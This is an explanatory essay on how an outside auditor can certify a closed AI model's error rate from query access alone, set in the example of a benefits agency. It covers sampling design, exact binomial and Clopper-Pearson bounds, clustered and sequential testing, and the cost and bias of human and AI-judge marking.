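# What Outside Testers Can Certify About a Closed AI Model's Reliability Using Only Queries

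## What an outside tester can see and what a reliability claim must state

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large AI models that they keep on their own servers. A customer sends text to the server and reads the text that comes back, but can't see the model's code, its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). This kind of access is called query access, or black-box access. The company that runs the model is the provider, and any outside party that tests it is an auditor, such as a regulator, an assurance firm, a researcher or a customer. An auditor can send a batch of questions, mark the answers right or wrong, and estimate how often the model errs. The formal result is a certificate, a statement that a named quantity lies below a threshold, for named inputs and a named model version, with a stated chance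 of being wrong.

Suppose a public agency buys access to a closed model to answer citizens' questions about benefits. Its staff now answer about 40,000 questions a month by hand, all submitted through a web form. Before the model takes over, the agency wants a certificate that at most 5% of the model's answers are wrong. Even at 5%, some 2,000 people a month would get a wrong answer, and a few of them would miss a deadline or never claim money they are legally owed. A regulator and an insurer who covers the agency's mistakes would also want to know the error rate. The provider may well leave the checking to the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its use, and acknowledges that factual statements in them "may be false, incomplete, misleading".

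Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access, partly because the provider gives away no trade secrets and the same test works on any kind of model, however the provider trained it. They also point out that evidence from queries is clearly attributable to the system. A wrong answer about housing benefit is wrong whatever the developers meant to build. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, but an error rate doesn't depend on either.

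### What a query returns

At a minimum, a query returns text or a refusal. OpenAI's *Create a model response* also lists optional outputs, including search results and log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a piece of text. It interests auditors because it offers a measure of the model's confidence without asking the model how sure it is.

In practice, the strongest models often don't provide log-probabilities. Most large models now generate hidden text, called reasoning, to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning off. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests to turn it off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run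 without reasoning. An auditor could turn reasoning off on Luna to get log-probabilities, but if the agency then runs Luna with reasoning on, the auditor has tested a different configuration from the one citizens will use.

The same instruction from OpenAI covers temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave the sampling settings out. The same question may therefore get a different answer on a second try, and the auditor cannot switch this variation off. This does little harm to an estimate of the error rate, because citizens will face the same variation and each marked answer is one draw from what they might receive. But if someone disputes a result, it may not be possible to reproduce it exactly.

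Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns the raw reasoning, but both supply a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that newer models omit it by default. Several of these newer models may refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in the answer, so an auditor who adds "show all your reasoning" to every question could cause refusals that no citizen would see. The auditor marks the answer, though the summary may help to explain a mistake.

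The scarce resource is labelled answers, meaning answers that a trusted method has marked right or wrong. Speed and price are rarely the obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 500 to 15,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's paid tier, and prices of $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. Suppose each question takes 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, counting the hidden reasoning, which the customer also pays for. A thousand questions would then cost $60, or $48 at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's lowest paid tier would process them in about four minutes. A caseworker who needs five minutes to mark each answer would take 83 hours to mark all thousand.

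Contracts can also restrict testing. Davidson, Muir, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five large providers' terms of service from November 2025 and found that the restrictions on users and researchers varied substantially in strictness and specificity. OpenAI's services agreement bars reverse engineering, circumventing rate limits, and extracting data in ways the service does not permit. Asking ordinary benefits questions would seem to breach none of these terms. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for business customers went further and prohibited using tools to "benchmark any Services", which on its face covers the agency's test. The company has since changed its name and revised the terms, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) dates from October 27. An auditor has to read the terms in force on the day of the test, and the agency would do well to settle the right to test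 before it signs.

### The model and the product around it

A tester's query passes through other software as well as the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists a request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen requests) and sampling logic as parts of the system around a model. On Claude Fable 5.2, customers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, answer requests that a classifier declines. An auditor who turns this option on may therefore be grading answers from more than one model and attributing them all to Fable. Model names can also mislead. OpenAI treats "gpt-5.6" as an alias and routes requests for it to gpt-5.6-sol.

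The agency would then add its own layers to the model. It would write a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, and would probably connect a search tool to its handbook of benefit rules. These additions could easily affect reliability more than the choice of model does. An assistant that looks up the current income limit will have a different error rate from one that recalls last year's limit from training, even if both use the same weights. So the agency can learn rather little from a provider's published test scores, and the auditor should send questions through the same interface that citizens will use, with every layer in place.

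That is easy when the agency owns the assistant and wants the test, but harder for a researcher who wants to certify a consumer chat product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the Claude apps run that model with their own system prompt, and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated access except through a developer's key or with explicit permission. A researcher who uses the developer interface instead can test at scale, but is testing a different product.

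### From "reliable" to a testable claim

No test result could contradict the sentence "the assistant is reliable", because it leaves open what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. A version that a test can settle looks like this:

> The assistant wrongly answers at most 5% of the questions citizens sent through the agency's web form in September and October 2026, with refusals counted as wrong. The claim covers the assistant as the agency configured it on November 2, 2026, running on one named model snapshot, and tested between November 2 and November 13. If an assistant's true error rate were above 5%, the test would pass it at most 5 times in 100.

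The claim has five parts: a quantity, a target population, a threshold, an allowed chance of error, and a model version with its dates.

The measure of reliability here is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong. People will mostly argue about what "wrong" means, but the error rate also depends on how refusals are counted. If they were excluded, an assistant could lower its error rate by declining every hard question.

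The target population is the set of inputs the claim covers, here about 80,000 logged questions. An error rate has no meaning without one, since the same assistant might be nearly perfect on office opening hours and poor on the rules for people with two part-time jobs. The rate is also an average. If questions about carers make up 2% of the log and the assistant gets half of them wrong, they add only one percentage point to the overall error rate, so the certificate can still be valid. An agency that worries about carers needs a separate claim about them, with its own sample.

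The two 5% figures in the claim are unrelated. The threshold is the share of wrong answers the agency will tolerate, while the allowed chance of error is how often it will tolerate a test passing an assistant that should have failed. This second figure describes the testing procedure, so it does not mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being good enough. That conclusion would also require an assumption, made before the test, about how common good assistants are.

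The claim must state which snapshot, or fixed state of the model, was tested. Providers differ in what they offer. Anthropic commits not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but warns that updates to the surrounding systems occasionally change behaviour slightly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a single snapshot with the same undated name as the product. The name alone may therefore not identify what the auditor tested, so the claim should also give the test dates, because an update could happen without notice.

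### Drawing the questions

To test the claim, the auditor numbers the logged questions and has a computer pick, say, 100 of them, with every question equally likely to be chosen. This is random sampling, and the auditor doesn't need to know beforehand where the errors are. They may cluster in one benefit or in long questions, or follow no pattern anyone can describe. The sample will still reflect them in proportion, apart from chance variation, which probability theory can quantify. Statisticians call such a method distribution-free because it works whatever the distribution of the data, provided the auditor draws the sample as the method requires. A long list of frequently asked questions is not a random sample, and neither is a set of examples that the provider picked.

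This depends on a property called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when swapping any two cases would leave the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though they are not independent (an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely). Random selection works like shuffling, so any of the 100 tested questions could equally well have swapped places with any of the 79,900 untested ones. This is the auditor's only justification for drawing conclusions about the untested questions from the tested ones.

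Applying results from the logged questions to future ones assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which a tester cannot verify with queries sent in November. If benefit rules change in January, January's questions will differ from October's in ways that a sample from October cannot show. People may also write differently to a chatbot than to a web form.

Questions in the log from the same citizen may not be independent. One citizen may send six questions about one claim, and an assistant that misreads the situation may get all six wrong. An auditor who draws 20 citizens at random and marks the answers to everything they sent may have 100 answers that hold much less information than answers to 100 separately drawn questions.

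### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A sample can mislead in either direction. The auditor may certify a bad assistant because the sample happened to miss its mistakes, or refuse a good one because the sample happened to hit them. Suppose the auditor marks 100 randomly drawn answers and certifies the assistant if the number of wrong ones stays within a fixed allowance. The binomial distribution, which gives the odds for repeated independent trials, yields these chances:

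| Wrong answers allowed in 100 | Chance of certifying an assistant with a true error rate just over 5% | Chance of refusing an assistant with a true error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 32% |
| 1 | 4% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 87% |

Only the last two rules meet the agency's limit of 5 in 100, and both would reject a good assistant more often than not. With the sample fixed at 100, a stricter rule lowers the risk of a wrongful pass but raises the risk of a wrongful refusal. A larger sample can lower both. A wrongful pass mostly harms the agency and a wrongful refusal mostly harms the provider, so they will tend to disagree about the rule. It is better for them to have that disagreement before anyone sees the results.

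Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough. They compare this to legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. The choice of presumption determines what it means when a test finds no errors. Suppose the auditor marks 20 random answers and all are correct. If the assistant was presumed reliable, that presumption stands, and the provider may announce that an independent test found no errors. But an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong, double the agency's 5% limit, would answer all 20 questions correctly about 12% of the time. If the agency instead presumes that the error rate exceeds 5%, 20 correct answers are too few to overturn the presumption, and the auditor issues no certificate. A certificate that errors are rare needs this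 second presumption, which gives the provider a reason to pay for a larger test instead of benefiting from a small one.

### Three grades of auditor

What an auditor can certify depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. The most restricted auditor sees only sampled cases, such as a file of questions and answers from the agency. That is enough to certify an average error rate, but only if someone the auditor trusts drew the sample at random. If the provider chose the cases, the auditor can still calculate an error rate, but it describes only the provider's selection.

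Cen and Alur use "black-box access" to mean that the auditor may choose the inputs. Such an auditor can draw the sample personally, which removes that worry. The auditor can also search for faults, for example by rewording a question five ways or inventing a claimant with an unusual household. This search finds faults that a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss, but it does not produce an error rate. An assistant could give 30 wrong answers to 200 deliberately awkward questions and still comfortably meet the 5% limit, so the auditor should report the search and the random sample separately.

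The third kind can read the code, and perhaps the weights. There are several degrees of partial access in between, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort into levels for outside evaluators. They count even sampling probabilities as grey-box access, a limited view of the internals, so an interface that stops returning log-probabilities gives testers less access. They object that current black-box testing amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That objection is fair for a test that relies on the model's account of itself, but much weaker for the agency's test, where a caseworker checks each answer against the benefit rules. They make a stronger argument that a model's behaviour may vary with its setting and that outside testing cannot cover every possible output. The agency's certificate is limited to one population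 and one configuration for that reason, and an auditor who wants to say what the assistant would do beyond them has a much stronger case for access to the internals.

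## Certifying an average error rate

Queries support claims about a model's average error rate best, because the calculation needs no assumption about how the model works. Suppose the agency's auditor marks the answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions and finds 30 wrong. The sample's error rate is 3%, but it may be low by chance, so the auditor needs an upper bound on the error rate over all 80,000 logged questions.

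### From a count of errors to an upper bound

Call the true error rate p and the number of marked answers n. If the draws are independent, any particular sequence of i wrong and n − i right answers has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The wrong answers can fall in C(n, i) different sets of positions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding up the cases from zero errors to k errors gives:

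> P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0 to k

To test the agency's threshold, the auditor sets p to 5%. An assistant with that error rate would make 30 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 answers only 0.13% of the time, and a higher error rate would make so few mistakes even less likely. Because 0.13% is below the 5% chance of a wrong certification that the agency allows, the auditor can reject the presumption that the assistant is too error-prone. This is the exact binomial test. With 1,000 answers, the auditor can use it to certify an assistant that makes 38 or fewer mistakes.

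The auditor gets an upper bound by trying other values of p. At 4.5%, the chance of 30 or fewer mistakes is 1.0%, which rules that rate out too. At 4%, the chance is 5.8%, too high to rule the rate out. The chance is exactly 5% when p is 4.05%. This value is called the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. The auditor can certify an error rate of at most 4.05% with 95% confidence. Standard software often prints a two-sided interval instead, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit and raises the upper limit to 4.26%.

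*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using AI models as markers, contains a short proof that the bound works. The bound falls below the true error rate only when the auditor has seen so few mistakes that a count that low had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the bound is too low less than 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The proof doesn't require a large sample or a bell curve. The bound equals the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, here 31 and 970, so nobody needs to search for the crossing point by hand. Bayesian statisticians use the same distribution to express beliefs, but *RubricWorld* (2026) points out that here it is only a way to compute the bound.

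The guarantee assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance, drew the questions independently and marked the answers correctly. Drawing without replacement from a log of 80,000 questions makes the sample slightly more informative than independent draws would, so the bound is slightly conservative.

### When the test finds no errors

With zero errors the formula shrinks to one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. If a is the allowed chance of error, the auditor needs a sample large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most a. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(a)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. At 95% confidence, a is 0.05:

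| Error rate to certify | Correct answers needed, with no errors | Marking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 250,000 hours |

Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the required sample size is always about 3 divided by the threshold. Making the threshold ten times lower therefore requires ten times as much marking. The bottom row would take one caseworker about 150 years, which rules out random sampling for failures that rare.

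The rule doesn't predict that a good system will make no errors. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point about a tool that flags AI-written text, and derives the same figure of 2,995 clean cases for that tool. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% comfortably meets the agency's threshold but would answer 59 questions without a mistake only 17% of the time. The 59-question test is short, but it is only useful for an assistant that almost never errs.

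### How many labelled answers to budget for

A sensible test plan allows for some errors. The required sample size then depends on how far the assistant's true error rate is below the threshold, which nobody knows before the test. The table shows sample sizes that keep the chance of wrongly certifying an assistant with a 5% error rate to at most 5%, and give a good assistant at least roughly an 80% chance of passing.

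| True error rate | Labelled answers | Errors allowed | Chance of passing | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | 2 | 87% | 10 hours |
| 2% | 234 | 6 | 81% | 20 hours |
| 3% | 630 | 22 | 80% | 53 hours |
| 4% | 2,700 | 116 | 80% | 225 hours |

The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so it more than quadruples when the true rate rises from 3% to 4%. The figure of 630 comes from a standard planning formula. An exact search shows that 601 answers with 21 errors allowed are just enough, but several sample sizes between 601 and 630 fall slightly short of 80% because the number of errors allowed must be a whole number.

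A provider who believes the error rate is about 2% might accept the 234-answer test. If the rate is really 3%, the assistant will probably fail that test even though it meets the threshold. A small pilot helps the auditor choose the test's size, but the auditor shouldn't add the pilot answers to the final count, because the pilot's results determined that size.

### Where the usual error bars fail

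Many published evaluations use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For a 95% interval, the shortcut adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) from the observed error rate r, where n is the number of results. A one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645 instead. For 30 errors in 1,000 results, this gives an upper bound of 3.9%, close enough to the exact 4.05% that the difference matters little.

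On a small test, the difference can decide the outcome. After two errors in 100 answers, the shortcut gives a bound of 4.3%, and the auditor would issue the certificate. The exact bound is 6.2%, so the auditor would not. Allowing two errors in 100 carries the 12% risk of a wrongful pass calculated earlier. With zero errors, the shortcut's interval has no width, so it gives an upper bound of 0% even after only 20 answers.

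Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem on 80,000 simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They also consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary and prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which adjusts the bell-curve formula.

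That seems good advice for describing a model's accuracy, but less good for setting a pass mark. Their simulations average results over true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, whereas a certificate has to hold at the assistant's actual accuracy, which is probably near the edge of that range. The one-sided Wilson bound drops below 5% after 52 answers with no errors, but an assistant that gets exactly 5% wrong has a 6.9% chance of answering 52 in a row correctly. The Clopper-Pearson bound requires 59 answers, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing such an assistant below the promised 5%.

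### Repeated answers and related questions

If an auditor short of questions asks each one several times, putting the answers into the binomial formula as if each came from a new question makes the bound far too tight. In the extreme case, the auditor could ask one question 1,000 times, get 1,000 correct answers and learn almost nothing about the other 79,999 questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the uncertainty in a model's estimated accuracy into two parts, one from the auditor's choice of questions and one from variation in the model's answers to the same question. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the estimate is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance within a question. Repeating questions reduces only the W/K term. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible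 to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Those savings leave out the work of marking the extra answers. If the agency in the same example can mark only 1,000 answers, asking 500 questions twice gives a variance a third larger than asking 1,000 questions once. The auditor should therefore use the marking capacity on new questions, unless the aim is to measure how much answers to the same question vary.

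Related questions cause a milder version of the same problem. Miller tested Anthropic models on three public tests and calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are translations of 250 school maths problems, it was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 answers were worth only about 700 independent ones.

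For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where c is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 answers came from 200 citizens with five questions each, and the correlation was 0.3. The factor would be 2.2, and the answers would be equivalent to about 455 independent ones. With the same 3% observed error rate, the upper bound would rise from 4.05% to roughly 4.7%. If the assistant got each citizen's questions either all right or all wrong, the sample would be equivalent to 200 independent answers, and the bound would be about 5.8%, too high for a certificate.

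The agency can avoid most of this problem if the auditor draws each question separately from the log. The bound for the log then holds even if the log is full of related questions, because the random draws are independent. The problem returns if the auditor draws citizens and uses all their questions, or takes one logged question and writes five variants of it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a test built from maths templates, handles such variants by giving each template its own baseline difficulty in the analysis. Where groups are unavoidable and few, even clustered standard errors may not make a small test's results reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the nominal coverage at every sample size.

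### What NIST's framework adds

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for AI tests, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). It separates two quantities that test reports often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's own variation. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from which questions happened to be in the test, so its intervals are wider. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

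The agency wants a form of generalized accuracy because it cares about all 80,000 questions, not just the 1,000 that the auditor marked. Its case is unusually favourable because the larger population exists and the auditor sampled it at random. A public benchmark's writers choose its questions, and the wider population is usually hypothetical, so a claim of generalized accuracy assumes that their choices resemble a random draw.

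Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model of this kind typically treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes that difficulties follow a common distribution, often a bell curve. It uses results from all 22 AI models to help estimate each question's difficulty. When the assumptions held, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

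Those assumptions might not hold for benefits questions. Most of the questions might be easy, with a small group that the assistant nearly always gets wrong, and a bell curve would describe them badly. According to NIST's summary of the report, mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, but a provider who fails a test could still dispute the choice of model for months. Testers would probably do better to base the pass or fail decision on the binomial bound, which leaves much less to argue about, and then use a mixed model to find out where the mistakes are.

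The mixed models serve that second purpose well. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging logical arguments. On the tables task, the models answered individual questions more consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, the questions were closer in difficulty, but the answers to each one varied more. An average error rate cannot distinguish these two patterns.

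### Run-to-run consistency as a separate claim

Two assistants with a 3% error rate would earn the same certificate even if their errors followed different patterns. One might always get the same 3% of questions wrong, perhaps those about a benefit that changed last year, while the other has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong. The agency could send questions about that benefit to a caseworker, but could do nothing similar for the second assistant. A citizen who asked the second assistant the same question twice might also get contradictory answers.

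In March 2026, Princeton researchers submitted *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* in response to a draft guide to automated tests, which NIST had announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends running every task several times (the researchers used five runs). They found that overall reliability, a score combining consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently.

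The agency can certify consistency with the tools it already has if it counts questions instead of answers. The auditor draws 400 questions, asks each one twice in separate conversations, and counts the mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer is right. The first assistant above would produce no mixed pairs, and the second would produce them for 5.8% of questions (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). If 12 of the 400 pairs are mixed, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of questions that produce mixed pairs is 4.8%. The independence assumption still holds because each question contributes only one result.

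Half the share of mixed pairs also estimates W, the variance within questions. With a 3% error rate and 3% mixed pairs, W is 0.015 out of a total variance of 0.029, so about half of the variation would come from the assistant's own inconsistency. This test only detects changes between right and wrong, so it counts an assistant as consistent whether it gives two different wrong answers or repeats the same one.

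### Checking the results before the test is over

Marking 630 answers takes a caseworker over a week, and the result may look obvious halfway through, but stopping an ordinary test at that point breaks its guarantee. Suppose the auditor recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every answer and issues the certificate as soon as it falls below 5%. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 5% could pass at answer 59 with no errors, at 93 with one, at 124 with two or at 153 with three. Any one of these pass marks would be sound on its own, but with all of them in use the assistant has a 10.6% chance of passing by answer 153. That chance keeps rising as the test goes on, and with no limit on the number of answers the assistant would eventually pass.

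Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same problem in website experiments, where companies monitor results continuously using methods designed for checking them only once. They propose a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the results after each answer and stop for any reason.

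One way to build such a test is to bet repeatedly against a particular value, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains. If the bets make a lot of money, the value is probably wrong. To bet against an error rate of 5%, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. If the true error rate is 5%, the game is fair, because 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.6 = 1. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average.

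By Ville's inequality, a player who starts with 1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore certifies the assistant when the stake reaches 20, whenever that happens. After 30 errors in 1,000 answers, the stake would be about 132. To get a full confidence sequence, the auditor plays a separate game against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the stake has never reached 20.

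The freedom to stop at any point requires stronger evidence. A run without errors has to last 144 answers instead of 59, and after exactly 1,000 answers the stake is high enough only with 33 errors or fewer, compared with 38 for the fixed test. Howard and colleagues found that one of their confidence sequences stayed less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals over a very large range of sample sizes.

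Testing takes fewer answers on average because some tests end early. If the auditor also stops and refuses the certificate once the stake falls below a quarter, standard approximations put the average length at roughly 430 answers when the true error rate is 3% and 240 when it is 5%. A fixed test of similar strength always takes 630. Some runs will take longer than 630, so the agency needs a reserve in the budget. With these multipliers, the game becomes the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents, and in its example an agent with a 90% success rate needs an average of 52 trials instead of a fixed 109. The paper also cites a classical result that no other test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample at the two rates it was designed to distinguish. The auditor doesn't know the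 true rate, though, and a bet designed for 3% is less efficient if the true rate is 1% or 4.5%.

Some methods save more queries but offer a different guarantee. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval becomes narrow enough or stops shrinking. In nine trials, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned queries, and the final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. But the plan was to ask roughly 200 questions ten times each, so there was a lot of repetition to remove. The comparison also doesn't measure how often a system with an error rate above a given limit would pass, which the agency's certificate has to control.

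One of the tool's default settings could also mislead an auditor. It makes the tool's estimates more conservative when measured performance falls below 1%, to avoid missing a rare success at a dangerous task. An auditor concerned with rare errors needs that caution when performance is near 100%. Recording each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0 would provide it.

### Stretching the marking budget

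An auditor who has some idea where the mistakes are can get a more precise estimate from the same number of markings. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the log into groups, samples each separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the log. Suppose 10% of the questions concern complicated households and the assistant gets 20% of them wrong, while its error rate on the rest is 1.1%, so the overall rate is again 3%. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduces the variance by about 11%. Giving the complicated households 30% of the sample reduces it by 38%. A bad guess about which group is difficult wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights come from the log. The simple binomial bound no longer applies to the weighted total, so the auditor needs a bound designed for strata.

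Stratification also helps with claims about small groups. Carers' questions make up 2% of the log, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, too few to certify a 5% error rate even if every answer were right. The auditor can instead draw questions directly from that group. 59 would be enough if every answer were right, but the auditor should draw more to allow for some errors, as in the main test.

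Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to choose the next question. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a quick guess at the score of every answer, for example from a smaller model. The auditor then selects answers to mark at random, favoring those where the guess looks least trustworthy, and uses each marking to correct the guesses. The method divides each correction by the answer's chance of selection, so an answer four times as likely to be picked counts a quarter as much. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the guesses are poor. In the paper's experiments, the method reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer marked answers than competing methods. It also remains valid under continuous checking.

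The method certifies the error rate in the pool of questions it samples from. To extend the claim to a wider population, *CELEUS* adds a correction that depends on the size of the pool. For a pool of 1,000 questions, with half of the 5% error allowance set aside for this step, the correction is 4.7 percentage points, nearly the agency's whole threshold. The agency does not need this correction because its pool is the full log, and its claim covers only the questions in that log.

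Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' records on the same questions to predict which questions will be informative. Their method matches the precision of plain random sampling with as little as a fifth of the queries. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the test grows. When they tried a simple bound that would be exact for a test of 1,200 answers, the margin of error was plus or minus 1.57, too wide to be informative about a quantity between 0 and 1. The method also needs records of earlier models, which the agency won't have at its first audit.

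Adaptive sampling isn't certain to help, even with good records. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combined similar predictions with confidence sequences and found that plain random sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. Bad predictions slow the test. So do rules that give some questions a very small chance of selection, because an unexpected result on one of them gets a very large weight. For a first certificate, 630 separately drawn questions are easier to explain to a regulator and leave less to dispute. After several audits on the same log, the agency would have the records to make adaptive sampling worth trying.

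## Deciding which answers are wrong

The binomial bound assumes that somebody has marked every sampled answer correctly. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 53 hours of marking for the 630-answer test would cost about $2,600. Generating the answers would cost about $30 at Anthropic's list prices for *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Auditors who can wait for results may pay less, since Anthropic charges half price for batch processing on its rate card for the earlier 5.1 models.

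Specialists cost more than caseworkers. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking AI markers, puts an oncologist's labelling time at up to $500 an hour, so a five-minute mark could cost over $40. Crowd workers are far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), they labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each. But cheap labels can be inaccurate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked people whether "they" meant one person or several, paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples, or $93.33 per 100 usable ones after discarding some workers' responses. Local students did better than the crowd workers but were still right only 80.8% of the time, which is not accurate enough to check whether an assistant is wrong one time in twenty.

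An AI model, called a judge model, can do the marking instead. GPT-5.2 labelled the TikTok comments for a tenth of a cent each. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, depending on the model. With the most expensive models, much of the saving over crowd workers can disappear. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, against £0.41 for labels from three crowd workers. The agency, though, is comparing the judge model with caseworkers, whose marks cost about $4.17 each. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 4.4 cents per mark if it read 3,000 tokens (the question, the answer and the relevant handbook pages) and wrote 500.

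### How judge models err

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that it flags as wrong, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that it flags as wrong. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and an assistant gets 300 out of 10,000 answers wrong, the judge flags 270 of the wrong answers and 485 of the 9,700 right ones. Counting the flags gives an error rate of 7.55% when the true rate is 3%, and nearly two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

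A lenient judge is more dangerous. With a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.01, an assistant that gets 7% of answers wrong appears to get only 4.4% wrong. After 10,000 judge marks, the binomial bound would be about 4.8%, and the auditor would certify a bad assistant. More judge marks would not correct the error, because they would only move the bound closer to 4.4%.

Recent measurements suggest that a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 are optimistic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports TPR − FPR, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The judge above scores 0.85, while the two judges Fiedler tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored between 0.40 and 0.67 on maths questions and between 0.09 and 0.53 on biology questions. On a 2025 benchmark that Fiedler cites, judge accuracies ranged from near chance to around 80%.

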